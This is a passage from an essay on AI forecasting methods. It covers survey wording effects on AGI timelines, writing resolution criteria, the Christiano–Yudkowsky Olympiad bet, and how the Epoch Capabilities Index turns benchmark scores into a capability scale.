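Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone being reached. The rest gave the probability of reaching it within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation of labour.

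The 69-year gap is odd. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it's hard to see which occupation would be left, so full automation should come at about the same time or sooner. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports an earlier gap of this kind. Researchers surveyed in 2016 put HLMI about 45 years away and full automation 122 years away.

The two dates come from different people, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some participants answered about HLMI (1,714 responses) and others about full automation (774). Because the organisers assigned the questions at random, the two groups should have held much the same beliefs about AI, and the most likely cause of the gap is the difference between the questions.

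The two questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The full automation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that seems impossible to automate may well give a later date.

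Grace and colleagues also suspect that some respondents took full automation to mean that firms had actually replaced their workers, although the instructions read "Think feasibility, not adoption". This is easy to believe, because Sarma and colleagues, who are policy researchers, misread the question the same way in a published report.

The calculation probably widens the gap further. The dates for a 10% chance are only ten years apart, 2027 and 2037. A modest difference in opinion can become a huge difference in years. Suppose 55% of a group are sure that an event will happen in 25 years and 45% are sure it never will. The average curve passes 50% in year 25. If a tenth of the group switches from the first opinion to the second, the curve never reaches 50%. Real answers are less extreme, but a small change in opinion can still move the date by many years wherever the average curve is nearly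 flat. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement calls.

Even when the definition stays the same, forecasts depend on how the question is asked. People who were asked for the year when HLMI would reach a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who were asked for its probability by a given year put it 34 years away.

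Respondents' beliefs also affect forecasts, even when the definition is the same. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, recruited mostly through a newsletter and social media posts by the AI Digest, an AI explainer project. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, 17 years before the researchers' date of 2047. Some of that difference may reflect the extra year of AI progress the survey's respondents had seen, since the researchers' date had moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. But people who follow AI forecasting for fun are also likely to expect fast progress. So wording probably explains most of the gap between 2047 and 2116, while much of the gap between 2030 and 2047 comes from who answered.

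Newer surveys haven't resolved this. Katja Grace ran the researcher survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* from October 2025 still listed the results as coming soon. In spring 2026, LEAP's panel, which includes experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events), gave a median of 2050 for AGI. LEAP's definition of AGI looks easier to meet than HLMI in most respects, because it excludes physical work, requires AI to do only 90% of tasks and allows AI to cost five times as much as a person. Yet the panel's date is later than 2047, the researchers' answer from three years earlier, even though AI progressed rapidly in between.

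These dates may all be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. That is a reason to make the dates earlier, though we can't tell from a mistake about next year's AI how long the last few tasks will take.

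Survey organisers can also report answers as if they had asked a different question. LEAP asked its panellists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world looked most like a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported it as a 23% probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected to this. If every panellist were certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, the average would also be 23%, even though they would all be certain that most of the panel would not choose it. The institute later corrected its wording.

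### Which event is worth forecasting

A good target tracks something people care about and is simple enough that everyone understands it the same way. It's also easier to work with if some forecasting method applies to it and it depends mainly on what AI can do. Few targets meet all these conditions. HLMI depends almost entirely on AI, but most of what people hope for or fear from AI would happen before machines could do everything. Transformative AI is important by definition, but it depends on laws, investment and public opinion as well as AI.

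Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that people tend to conflate when they give a single date for AGI. A capability exists once some system has it, even if only inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people build the capability into widely used products and work. Transformation starts when the effects show up in productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

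Which stage to forecast depends on the decision. An official responsible for cybersecurity needs to know when the first dangerous system will exist, which could be long before AGI by any definition. An official who plans retraining for displaced workers can watch deployment and usually has more time. In RAND's 2024 exercises, participants' policy advice varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they would get.

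The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would drop AGI as a target. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they contrast it with the first atomic bomb, which everyone could see had worked and which changed world politics at once. They don't expect AGI to be obvious to everyone when it is built, or to have such immediate effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three groups and find a problem with each. Definitions based on impact, such as OpenAI's, describe the state of the world, so no laboratory test of an AI can show that it meets them. For example, an AI can't outperform medical researchers if nobody allows it to run trials on patients, however capable it is. Definitions based on a system's inner workings, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect, are very hard to check. Definitions based on test results are easy to check but encourage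 companies to build systems that pass the tests and do little else. Their examples of this third group include a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", which uses exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

Their other argument is that AGI would change little at first, because people took decades to reorganise work around electricity and computers. This argument depends much more on a disputed forecast. Factories took two to four decades to get large productivity gains from electricity, but companies can distribute software almost instantly, and Sarma and colleagues point out that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A company can also use AI to speed up its own AI research without waiting for the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this would go very far, but they accept that they could be wrong and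 want early warning if they are. They add that definitions of AGI wouldn't provide that warning, which is a good reason to forecast the automation of AI research directly.

A specific event can still be hard to observe. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. No company will ever face that choice, so outsiders would have to use other evidence to infer what a company would choose.

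Businesses have run into the same difficulty. According to *Why there is no AGI*, OpenAI's 2019 agreement with Microsoft allowed OpenAI's board to declare that it had achieved AGI, which would have ended Microsoft's rights to its technology. In April 2026 the companies replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032, which is a poor proxy for AGI but leaves neither side able to dispute whether the date has passed.

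### What a forecast rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that the more a scientific claim rules out, the more information it contains. "It will rain or it won't" rules out nothing, so it contains no information about the weather. "It will rain tomorrow" rules out a dry day, and "it will rain tomorrow between two and three" rules out much more. But a claim that rules out more is also less likely to be true, so a forecaster who only wants to avoid being wrong will rule out as little as possible.

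Many confident statements about AI are too vague to be proved wrong. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, contrasts "AIs can never reason" with a claim that an AI will never beat a human at Go. After a program beat a top professional at Go in 2016, anyone who had made the Go claim had to admit a mistake, but someone who had said AIs can never reason could reply that the program wasn't really reasoning. Enthusiasts are similarly vague when they predict that AI will be "as smart as PhDs" rather than that it will pass a particular university's qualifying exam.

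Carlini wrote roughly 30 questions to help people be more specific. Half ask for the probability of an event, and the others ask for a range that the respondent is 90% sure will contain the right number. Carlini offered to email respondents their answers once a year from 2026 to 2030, because people easily forget what they once considered impossible. The ranges illustrate Popper's point, since someone who says that a score will be between 0 and 100% can't be wrong but has ruled out nothing. Someone who gives narrow ranges will have a few misses, and at 90% confidence, one or two out of 15 should miss.

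Forecasts stated as probabilities are harder to prove wrong. If a forecaster gives an event an 8% chance and it happens, the forecast isn't strictly wrong, because 8% events do happen. The result only counts against the forecaster, by an amount that depends on what others predicted. It counts heavily compared with a rival who gave the event 80%, but hardly compared with one who gave it 10%. These differences add up over many questions, which is why Carlini asks 30.

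A precise test can also be too hard to be informative. Suppose a sceptic thinks language models lack something essential to intelligence, and agrees to reconsider if an AI regularly invents new mathematics during ordinary programming jobs. That is a fair test, but AI would fail it for a long time even if the sceptic was wrong. A test is more useful if the sceptic and the optimist expect different results from it soon.

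### When the proxy takes the blame

Even a precise prediction rarely tests only the belief that led to it. A theory leads to a prediction only when combined with other assumptions, such as that the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone can't show which. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended it to knowledge in general.

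Scientists who blame the other assumptions instead of the theory are sometimes right. In the 1840s Uranus was drifting from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations put it. They later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain a deviation in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan didn't exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the deviation. Both proposals were reasonable because astronomers could check them by looking for a planet in a predicted place.

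AI forecasts are especially prone to this problem because they depend heavily on proxies. Suppose a forecaster believes that companies will soon automate AI research, and therefore predicts a time horizon of 160 hours on METR's tasks by the end of 2027. If METR reports 60 hours, the forecaster can say, perhaps correctly, that the tasks were unrepresentative, that METR gave the model too little computation, or that the best model was still secret.

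The damage a miss should do depends on how much the forecaster trusted the proxy beforehand. Call the main belief *H* and the assumption that the proxy works *A*. If they are independent, and the prediction comes true only when both hold, then

$$P(H \mid \text{miss}) = \frac{P(H)\,\bigl(1 - P(A)\bigr)}{1 - P(H)\,P(A)}$$

If the forecaster gives *H* an 80% chance and the proxy a 60% chance of working, a miss lowers confidence in *H* only to about 62%. If the proxy has a 95% chance of working, a miss lowers it to about 17%. A forecaster who calls a benchmark excellent before the result and worthless afterwards is claiming the higher chance to sound testable, then switching to the lower one to avoid changing their mind.

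The best protection is to write down in advance what each result would change. The forecaster above might publish this, starting from a 50% chance that companies will automate AI research by 2030:

| Result by the end of 2027 | Chance of this result | New probability of automation by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| METR reports at least 160 hours | 50% | 65% |
| METR reports less, with long enough tasks | 30% | 25% |
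| METR can't measure horizons that long | 20% | 50% |

The new probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, must average to the original 50%, and these do. This check catches the common mistake of planning to become more confident after a hit but stay just as confident after a miss. Someone who does this either hasn't thought about the miss or doesn't plan to count it.

An excuse made after the result can still be legitimate if it leads to a new test, as the astronomers' did. For example, if the forecaster thinks METR gave the model too little computation, someone can test the model again with more.

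### Writing the resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the written rules for how and when people will answer a forecasting question. Writing them is harder than it looks. For example, almost every word needs a rule in the seemingly specific prediction that a leading AI company will have automated most of its research by the end of 2028.

The writer of a forecasting question can start by defining which labs it covers. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster in the group Samotsvety, discusses the phrase "leading lab" in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*. Because a list of names would miss newcomers, Samotsvety counted any lab that, in the past two years, had done a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at that time. This definition can include newcomers, but it works only as long as somebody publishes the size of the largest runs.

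The writer also needs to define the quantity, since "most of its research" could mean most of the hours, the tasks or the results. An expert panel in 2020 and 2021 estimated that AI could automate 47% of the time people spend washing dishes within ten years, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* reasonably questions what that means. Companies also tend to replace work with something different. In Sempere's examples, a restaurant owner might design a new menu that suits machines instead of automating the old kitchen, and portable music players gave people another way to hear music without automating concert halls. An AI company might run thousands of cheap experiments that no human researcher would have bothered with. If those experiments count as research, the automated share could pass 50% while people do the same work as before.

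Even a measure in physical units, such as computation per dollar, can be ambiguous. Sempere points out that its value depends on the precision of the arithmetic and on whether multiplying two numbers and adding the result counts as one operation or two. The dollar amount is also unclear if a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the investor's chips.

The writer also has to decide whether the company must pass the 50% threshold by the end of 2028 or the public must know by then that it has. A company could pass 50% in November and not reveal it until the following spring. Requiring public evidence by the deadline makes the question easy to settle, but forecasters then partly have to predict how secretive the company will be.

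Someone also has to judge whether the prediction came true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades well-known public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had marked one as a hit and four as misses, including the predictions that AI would write 90% of code and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. These checks are worthwhile, but the forecasters hadn't agreed to the grader's reading of their predictions. For example, whether AI wrote 90% of code depends on whose code counts, and one company can reach that level years before the rest of the industry.

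Finally, the writer has to plan for the source to change. The AI Digest survey used the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its own models. In the version that *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reproduces, the question was whether the scores before safety measures would exceed those of o1-preview by 31 December 2025. For persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs, the median forecaster gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from medium to high. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, so the organisers voided that part of the question.

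That decision didn't make AI any more or less persuasive, but it meant that everyone who had thought about the question lost the chance to learn from it. The organisers could have named a fallback, such as an independent experiment on persuasion, or stated that removing the category would count as "no". Either choice would have let forecasters know what they were predicting, though both have drawbacks. A fallback may measure something different, and counting removal as "no" would make the question partly about OpenAI's internal policy.

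Criteria can also become hard to apply when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A long-running Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass four tests. One is a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The test must be of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize, a competition last held in 2019. Another is the SAT mathematics exam for US college applicants, and the system must have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. That limit was a sensible precaution against memorisation when researchers built small, specialised systems. Modern language models learn from a large part of the internet, and their developers rarely publish what the training data contained. People could therefore disagree about whether a model qualifies even if it can do everything the question's author had in mind.

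Sarma and colleagues point out that the need for clear criteria introduces a bias. A question writer has to replace AGI with a narrower target that people can verify, and narrow targets are usually easier to reach. This probably makes dates on forecasting platforms earlier than dates from surveys with broader definitions. Between 2020 and early 2026, the Metaculus date for AGI moved from about 2070 to about 2033, but both dates are for when Metaculus's own criteria will be met.

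Some problems remain even if the criteria are perfect. Sempere points out that nobody will be around to collect on a correct prediction of human extinction. Forecasters also have an incentive to answer "no" to a question about unimaginable wealth, because a reward for answering "yes" would be worth little in a world where everyone was rich. If a forecast of a 30% risk of disaster persuades a government to act, the disaster may not happen, and nobody can tell whether 30% was right. Asking for the risk if the government does nothing keeps the warning from changing the answer, but nobody can settle that question once the government has acted.

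Forecasters can avoid the long wait by predicting what another group will say in a year's time, but the quick answer they get is only about that group's opinion.

### The Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six very difficult problems worth seven points each. Each estimated the probability that an AI built before the contest would perform at gold-medal level, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave it less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. They staked their reputations rather than money.

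An existing challenge for AI at the Olympiad required developers to release their system openly before the contest. Yudkowsky left that condition out of the bet's terms because he didn't want a bet about ability to depend on whether a company would publish its model. Christiano also gave a separate, lower probability of 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem of the year, with a rule for deciding in advance which problem that was.

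According to AI Forecast Ledger, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a gold-medal result, so Yudkowsky won. But the system solved only five of the six problems, and the one it missed was the hardest under Christiano's rule. Christiano was therefore on the wrong side of the gold-medal prediction but on the right side of the one about the hardest problem.

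The win is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's judgement. If we treat the two limits as their forecasts, Yudkowsky gave the result twice the probability that Christiano did. Someone who had considered them equally reliable on this question should now favour Yudkowsky two to one. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, which is almost no evidence. Both thought a win was unlikely, so only a win could provide more than slight evidence about whose judgement was better.

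The gold medal settled very little about the larger disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Neither had derived his probabilities from his general view of AI in a way that others could check, so Christiano could admit to underestimating progress in mathematics and still expect smooth economic growth. The path to the medal doesn't clearly favour Yudkowsky's view either. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28, one point below gold, although they took much longer than the contest allows. Going from 28 to 35 in a year is fast, but the starting score was already close to gold.

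Sempere notes that the 2021 debate didn't lead to a string of $100,000 bets, and takes this as a sign that some views about AI yield no firm predictions until a catastrophe happens. This is a serious weakness in a view, but it doesn't prove the view false, since a geologist can be right that a fault will produce a major earthquake and still have nothing to bet on this year.

### Many small questions for one large one

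One objection to the Olympiad bet is that only trivial claims can be made precise. People care whether AI will transform research or take power from humans, but the bet is about a school mathematics contest. Defining a question more carefully can make it less relevant to what people wanted to know. Sempere similarly complains that no decision depends on the answers to many existing questions, such as how many papers on language processing will appear online by 2030.

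One option is to use several imperfect questions together. Sempere recommends *Future Indices*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that combines overlapping questions on a topic into a summary index. For the automation of AI research, the questions might cover how long a task AI can finish, how much faster researchers work with it, whether companies hire fewer junior researchers, and whether an AI has found a training method that several companies adopt. None of these developments is the same as automating research, but it would be strange for all of them to happen unless automation were well under way.

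Bundles help because their questions can fail for different reasons. If each of five questions has an independent 20% chance of giving a misleading answer, the chance that most of them mislead is only about 6%. But if all five depend on the same organisation's test, one fault could make them all misleading, and the risk could stay at 20%. So the writer should look for different kinds of evidence, such as tests, company accounts and staff surveys, even if some are noisier.

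The forecaster also has to say beforehand how the answers combine. Otherwise, a forecaster who sees three hits out of five may be tempted to decide that those three were the ones that mattered. A simple rule, such as counting the "yes" answers, is often enough, though it treats a new training method and a small change in hiring as equally important. Anyone who disagrees with the weights can publish different ones before the results come in.

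Bundles take more work to write, and Sempere admits that forecasters can find a series of very similar questions dull. Bundles also can't make every concept precise. "Disempowering humanity" stays ambiguous however many questions are asked about it, because people disagree about what would count as losing power. But when people disagree about how AI will enter the economy, a mixed result can be more useful than a single answer. If most of the capability questions resolve "yes" and most of the deployment questions resolve "no", then capable AI exists but people aren't using it. Forecasters couldn't learn this from a single date for AGI.

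## Turning test scores into a scale of capability

Forecasters who track AI progress through test scores have to decide how to combine results from dozens of tests, when a point on one isn't worth the same as a point on another. Even within a single test, the last ten points can be much harder or much easier to gain than the first ten.

### Why a raw score is a poor axis

A test can only show differences between models within a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, even though the second was much more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning. The lower limit can be above 0%, since guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, and the upper limit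 can be below 100%, since mistakes in the answer key can cost even a perfect model points.

As models improve, their scores on a test tend to follow an S-shaped curve, which starts flat, climbs steeply and levels off. Forecasters who extend the steep part will soon predict scores above 100%, and those who look only at the flat top may conclude that AI has stopped improving. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a single benchmark is rarely useful for long enough to support a long-range forecast.

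How fast a score rises also depends on how the designers chose the questions. Suppose questions range in difficulty from 1 to 100, and a model correctly answers every question up to its own level. One test has 100 questions spread evenly over the whole range, and another has 100 questions with difficulties from 51 to 60. When a model improves from level 50 to level 60, its score rises from 50% to 60% on the first test and from 0% to 100% on the second.

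Designers tend to build tests like the second one because they want to distinguish between the best current models. A sudden rise in scores may therefore be due more to that choice than to a sudden improvement in AI.

A test score doesn't show how much the next few points matter. An autopilot that chose the right control input 99% of the time would crash constantly, so nearly all its value comes from the last fraction of a percent. By contrast, an AI that made a scientific breakthrough on 1% of its attempts would already be very valuable. Gregory Lewis (2026) uses similar examples in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, which argues that we have no measure of how much more capable one AI is than another.

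### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale only puts things in order, as finishing positions in a race do. On an interval scale, equal steps also represent equal differences, so going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise in temperature as going from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water, not the absence of heat. A ratio scale, such as length in metres or temperature in kelvin, has a true zero, so one value can also be twice another.

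| Scale | What people may change without losing information | Claim about AI that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any relabelling that keeps the order | "The new model is better" |
| Interval | The zero point and the size of the unit | "Progress is accelerating" |
| Ratio | Only the size of the unit | "The new model is twice as capable" |

Many common claims about AI progress, such as that it is accelerating, need more than an ordinal scale. Suppose three models, released a year apart, have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady progress. Squaring the numbers gives 1, 4 and 9, which looks like acceleration, and taking square roots gives 1, 1.41 and 1.73, which looks like a slowdown. All three versions put the models in the same order, so if the tests show only the order, the results give no reason to prefer one version over the others.

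Using each model's rank as its score doesn't help either. Lewis imagines a company that could release a large improvement all at once or divide it into 100 small releases. The second plan would add 100 places instead of one to a chart of ranks, although the final model would be the same.

Test scores are a ratio scale for the number of questions answered correctly. A pupil who gets six questions out of ten right has 50% more correct answers than one who gets four, but isn't 50% better at mathematics. To describe how fast ability is improving, a forecaster needs a way to convert scores into amounts of ability.

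### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known attempt. It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The central equation is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *C*<sub>m</sub> is the capability of model *m* (its ECI), and *D*<sub>b</sub> is the difficulty of benchmark *b*. If the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α<sub>b</sub> determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. The link function σ converts the result into a percentage. Epoch uses the S-shaped logistic curve for this function.

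Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same improvement takes about 13 points. ARC-AGI is therefore better than WeirdML at separating models close to that difficulty, but worse at separating models far from it.

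Epoch estimates capability, difficulty and slope, which can't be observed directly, by finding the values that together best fit all the scores. This is possible because the same models take several tests. For example, suppose two tests both have a slope of 1. On the easier test, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, so the logistic curve puts B two units above A. On the harder test, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, so C is two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, even though the two never took the same test, and the equation predicts that C would score 98% on the easier one.

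The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch therefore sets the scale by convention, assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The 2025 paper used a different convention, under which GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model with an ECI of 150 isn't 15% more capable than one with 130. If the equation is right, though, the ECI is an interval scale, and forecasters can use it to compare rates of progress.

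### What the Rosetta Stone paper found

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Among models that set a new record when they came out, they found that capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They didn't use release dates to calculate capability, so the method did not assume the roughly straight line.

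Extending that line for three years gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, a gain three times as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Few people have a clear idea of what such a model could do, so Ho and colleagues also converted the forecast into a time horizon of 17 weeks. The growth rate is uncertain by only about a fifth in either direction, but the interval for the time horizon is 2.6 to 30 weeks, because each step up the capability scale multiplies the horizon.

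They also checked what the method would have predicted in September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date as a hard test because the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were just arriving.

An analysis that looked for a change in the rate of progress found one in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. A forecaster who accepts this change would expect a gain of about 2.1 units over three years instead of 1.65.

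The evidence for an acceleration is modest. When Ho and colleagues tried their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Reasoning models provide an independent explanation for faster progress, but the estimated acceleration begins several months before the first of them.

Epoch AI has changed the index considerably since the paper. By June 2026, it was using 41 benchmarks. The paper gave one best estimate for each capability, whereas the version in use in December 2026 gives a 90% interval of plausible values around each score and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition, and every other model's interval is relative to them.

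These intervals are narrower than a forecaster's real uncertainty. They account for noise in the scores, but not for the possibility that one number can't describe a model, that the logistic curve is the wrong one, or that a different set of benchmarks would have given a different answer.

A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI. The rule excludes models tested mostly on tasks that are far too hard or too easy for them, since such scores do little to help place a model on the scale. The rule could become harder to meet as models improve. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench wouldn't count towards its four, so the index depends on a steady supply of harder tests.

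### How the link function can reverse a trend

The choice of curve can decide whether AI seems to be speeding up. Suppose a model scores 50% on a test, the next one scores 90% a year later, and a third scores 99% a year after that. With the logistic curve, capability depends on the odds of a right answer:

$$C - D = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the slope α is 1, the three models are 0, 2.20 and 4.60 units above the test's difficulty. The second step, of 2.40 units, is larger than the first.

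The older convention in item response theory was to use the bell curve. A score of 90% then means that a model is 1.282 standard deviations above the test's difficulty, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below that point. For 99%, the figure is 2.326. Now the second step is smaller than the first:

| How progress is measured | From 50% to 90% | From 90% to 99% | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
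| Percentage points | 40 | 9 | Slowing down |
| Normal link | 1.28 | 1.04 | Slowing down |
| Logistic link | 2.20 | 2.40 | Speeding up |

Both link functions turn higher scores into higher capabilities, and both fit these three results perfectly. They differ only in the assumed relationship between ability and right answers.

Enough data can sometimes show which curve is better. Chess ratings originally used the bell curve, which implied that much weaker players would almost never win. They won more often than that, so chess organisations switched to the logistic curve, which allows for more upsets. AI benchmarks provide much weaker evidence because the two curves differ mainly at very high and very low scores, where a few faulty questions can change the result. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It explained roughly 87% of the variation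 in scores, about the same as the logistic curve.

Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the ECI as a whole. The curves are nearly the same in the middle of the range, and most models have middling scores on at least some tests. Replacing every ECI score with the model's rank gives a similar-looking chart, with a correlation of about 0.97. The choice of curve matters more for small differences between recent models, and it would matter much more if no tests were difficult for the best models.

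### The case that capability has no good y-axis

Lewis's main objection would remain even if everyone agreed on the curve. Getting from a score to something people care about takes two steps. The first goes from the score to the skill the test measures, such as answering mathematics questions. The second goes from that skill to what the forecaster wanted to know, such as how good the model is at mathematics.

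A claim about order can hold even when both connections are loose. Someone who does better on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics, even if the test is mediocre. A claim about amounts needs both connections to be very tight, as they are in sprinting, where a person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. We can also measure how fast footballers run, and faster ones tend to be better, but nobody thinks that a player who runs 10% faster is a 10% better footballer.

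Better statistics can only fix the first step. If every benchmark had the same slope, a one-point gain would multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every test, so a point would have a definite meaning. The ECI's benchmarks have different slopes, so a ten-point gain roughly doubles the odds on WeirdML and multiplies them by about eight on ARC-AGI. Epoch could select benchmarks with equal slopes, but the scale would still measure success at answering benchmark questions.

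Epoch AI goes further in its guide to the index, claiming that a ten-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, although it warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. One comparison in the 2025 paper counts against this claim. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 was perhaps double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, but many people had been more impressed by the earlier step. They suggest that people got used to the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that the estimates for old models are unreliable. Lewis's explanation is that the sizes of the steps come from the modelling assumptions, so there was little reason to expect them to match anyone's impressions.

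Tests also change as the models do. If AI progress slows to half its former pace but new tests are twice as sensitive to small differences, scores on the new tests will rise as fast as scores on the old ones did. The ECI can correct for this because it estimates each test's slope, using models that have taken both old and new tests. But the correction works only if every test's curve has the same shape, so that going from 50% to 73% always represents the same gain as going from 73% to 88%. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

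Lewis thinks something like this could explain the acceleration in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Adding them may have shifted the meaning of "capability" towards whatever the newest models were best at. Lewis found in Epoch's data that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones.

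That pattern is consistent with both an artefact and real acceleration. The new tests may be more sensitive, with the index correcting for this as intended. Older tests may also look less sensitive than they are because recent models score close to the maximum on them. Lewis acknowledges both possibilities and calls the case for an artefact far from conclusive. Epoch found a similar acceleration in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, which would normally be good confirmation. Lewis replies that these series could share the fault, and makes a related argument about the tasks behind time horizons. Until someone settles the question, a forecaster should probably make one projection at the faster pace and another at the average pace, and treat the gap between them as part of the uncertainty.

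### What the index can still support

The ECI is worth taking seriously because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others, just as people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. Among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation explains 81% of the variation on average, using one number per model. But it misses some specialisation. In the 2025 data, Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

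The index also agrees with measures it doesn't use. Ho and colleagues fitted a line predicting the logarithm of METR's time horizons from capability, using about 60% of the models, and tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Estimated capability also rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation.

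Lewis accepts that the measures have something in common. Their agreement makes the order of the models more credible and shows that forecasters can often convert one scale into another, but it doesn't show which scale measures amounts of capability. The ECI has risen roughly in a straight line while time horizons have doubled every few months. Because the ECI tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, the same progress can look steady on an ECI chart and explosive on a time-horizon chart.

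For many purposes, a scale only needs to put models in the right order. A company choosing between two models needs to know which is better, and a government may only need to know whether any model has passed a danger threshold. Order is also enough to determine whether any model reaches an ECI of 180 by the end of 2027. Stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others would move the threshold along with the models, so the answer would stay the same. But a forecaster who predicts the answer by extending a straight line also relies on the spacing between scores. The forecast can still be good if the line has predicted well in the past, whether or not equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of anything.

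People can also compare the sizes of some gaps without an exact scale. Lewis gives the example of democracy, which has no unit, though the United States is clearly much further from North Korea than from Iceland. Similarly, we can be confident that AI improved more between GPT-2 and GPT-5 than between two minor updates of the same model.

The scale could also improve. Early thermometers had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, so scales based on them didn't match. Physicists gradually improved their instruments and theory together until temperature had a meaning that didn't depend on the liquid. Lewis thinks AI measurement might develop this way but doubts it will happen soon. Different measures of AI progress produce curves with different basic shapes, a larger discrepancy than the slight one between mercury and alcohol, and AI has few fixed points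 comparable to the freezing and boiling of water.

### Counting solved problems

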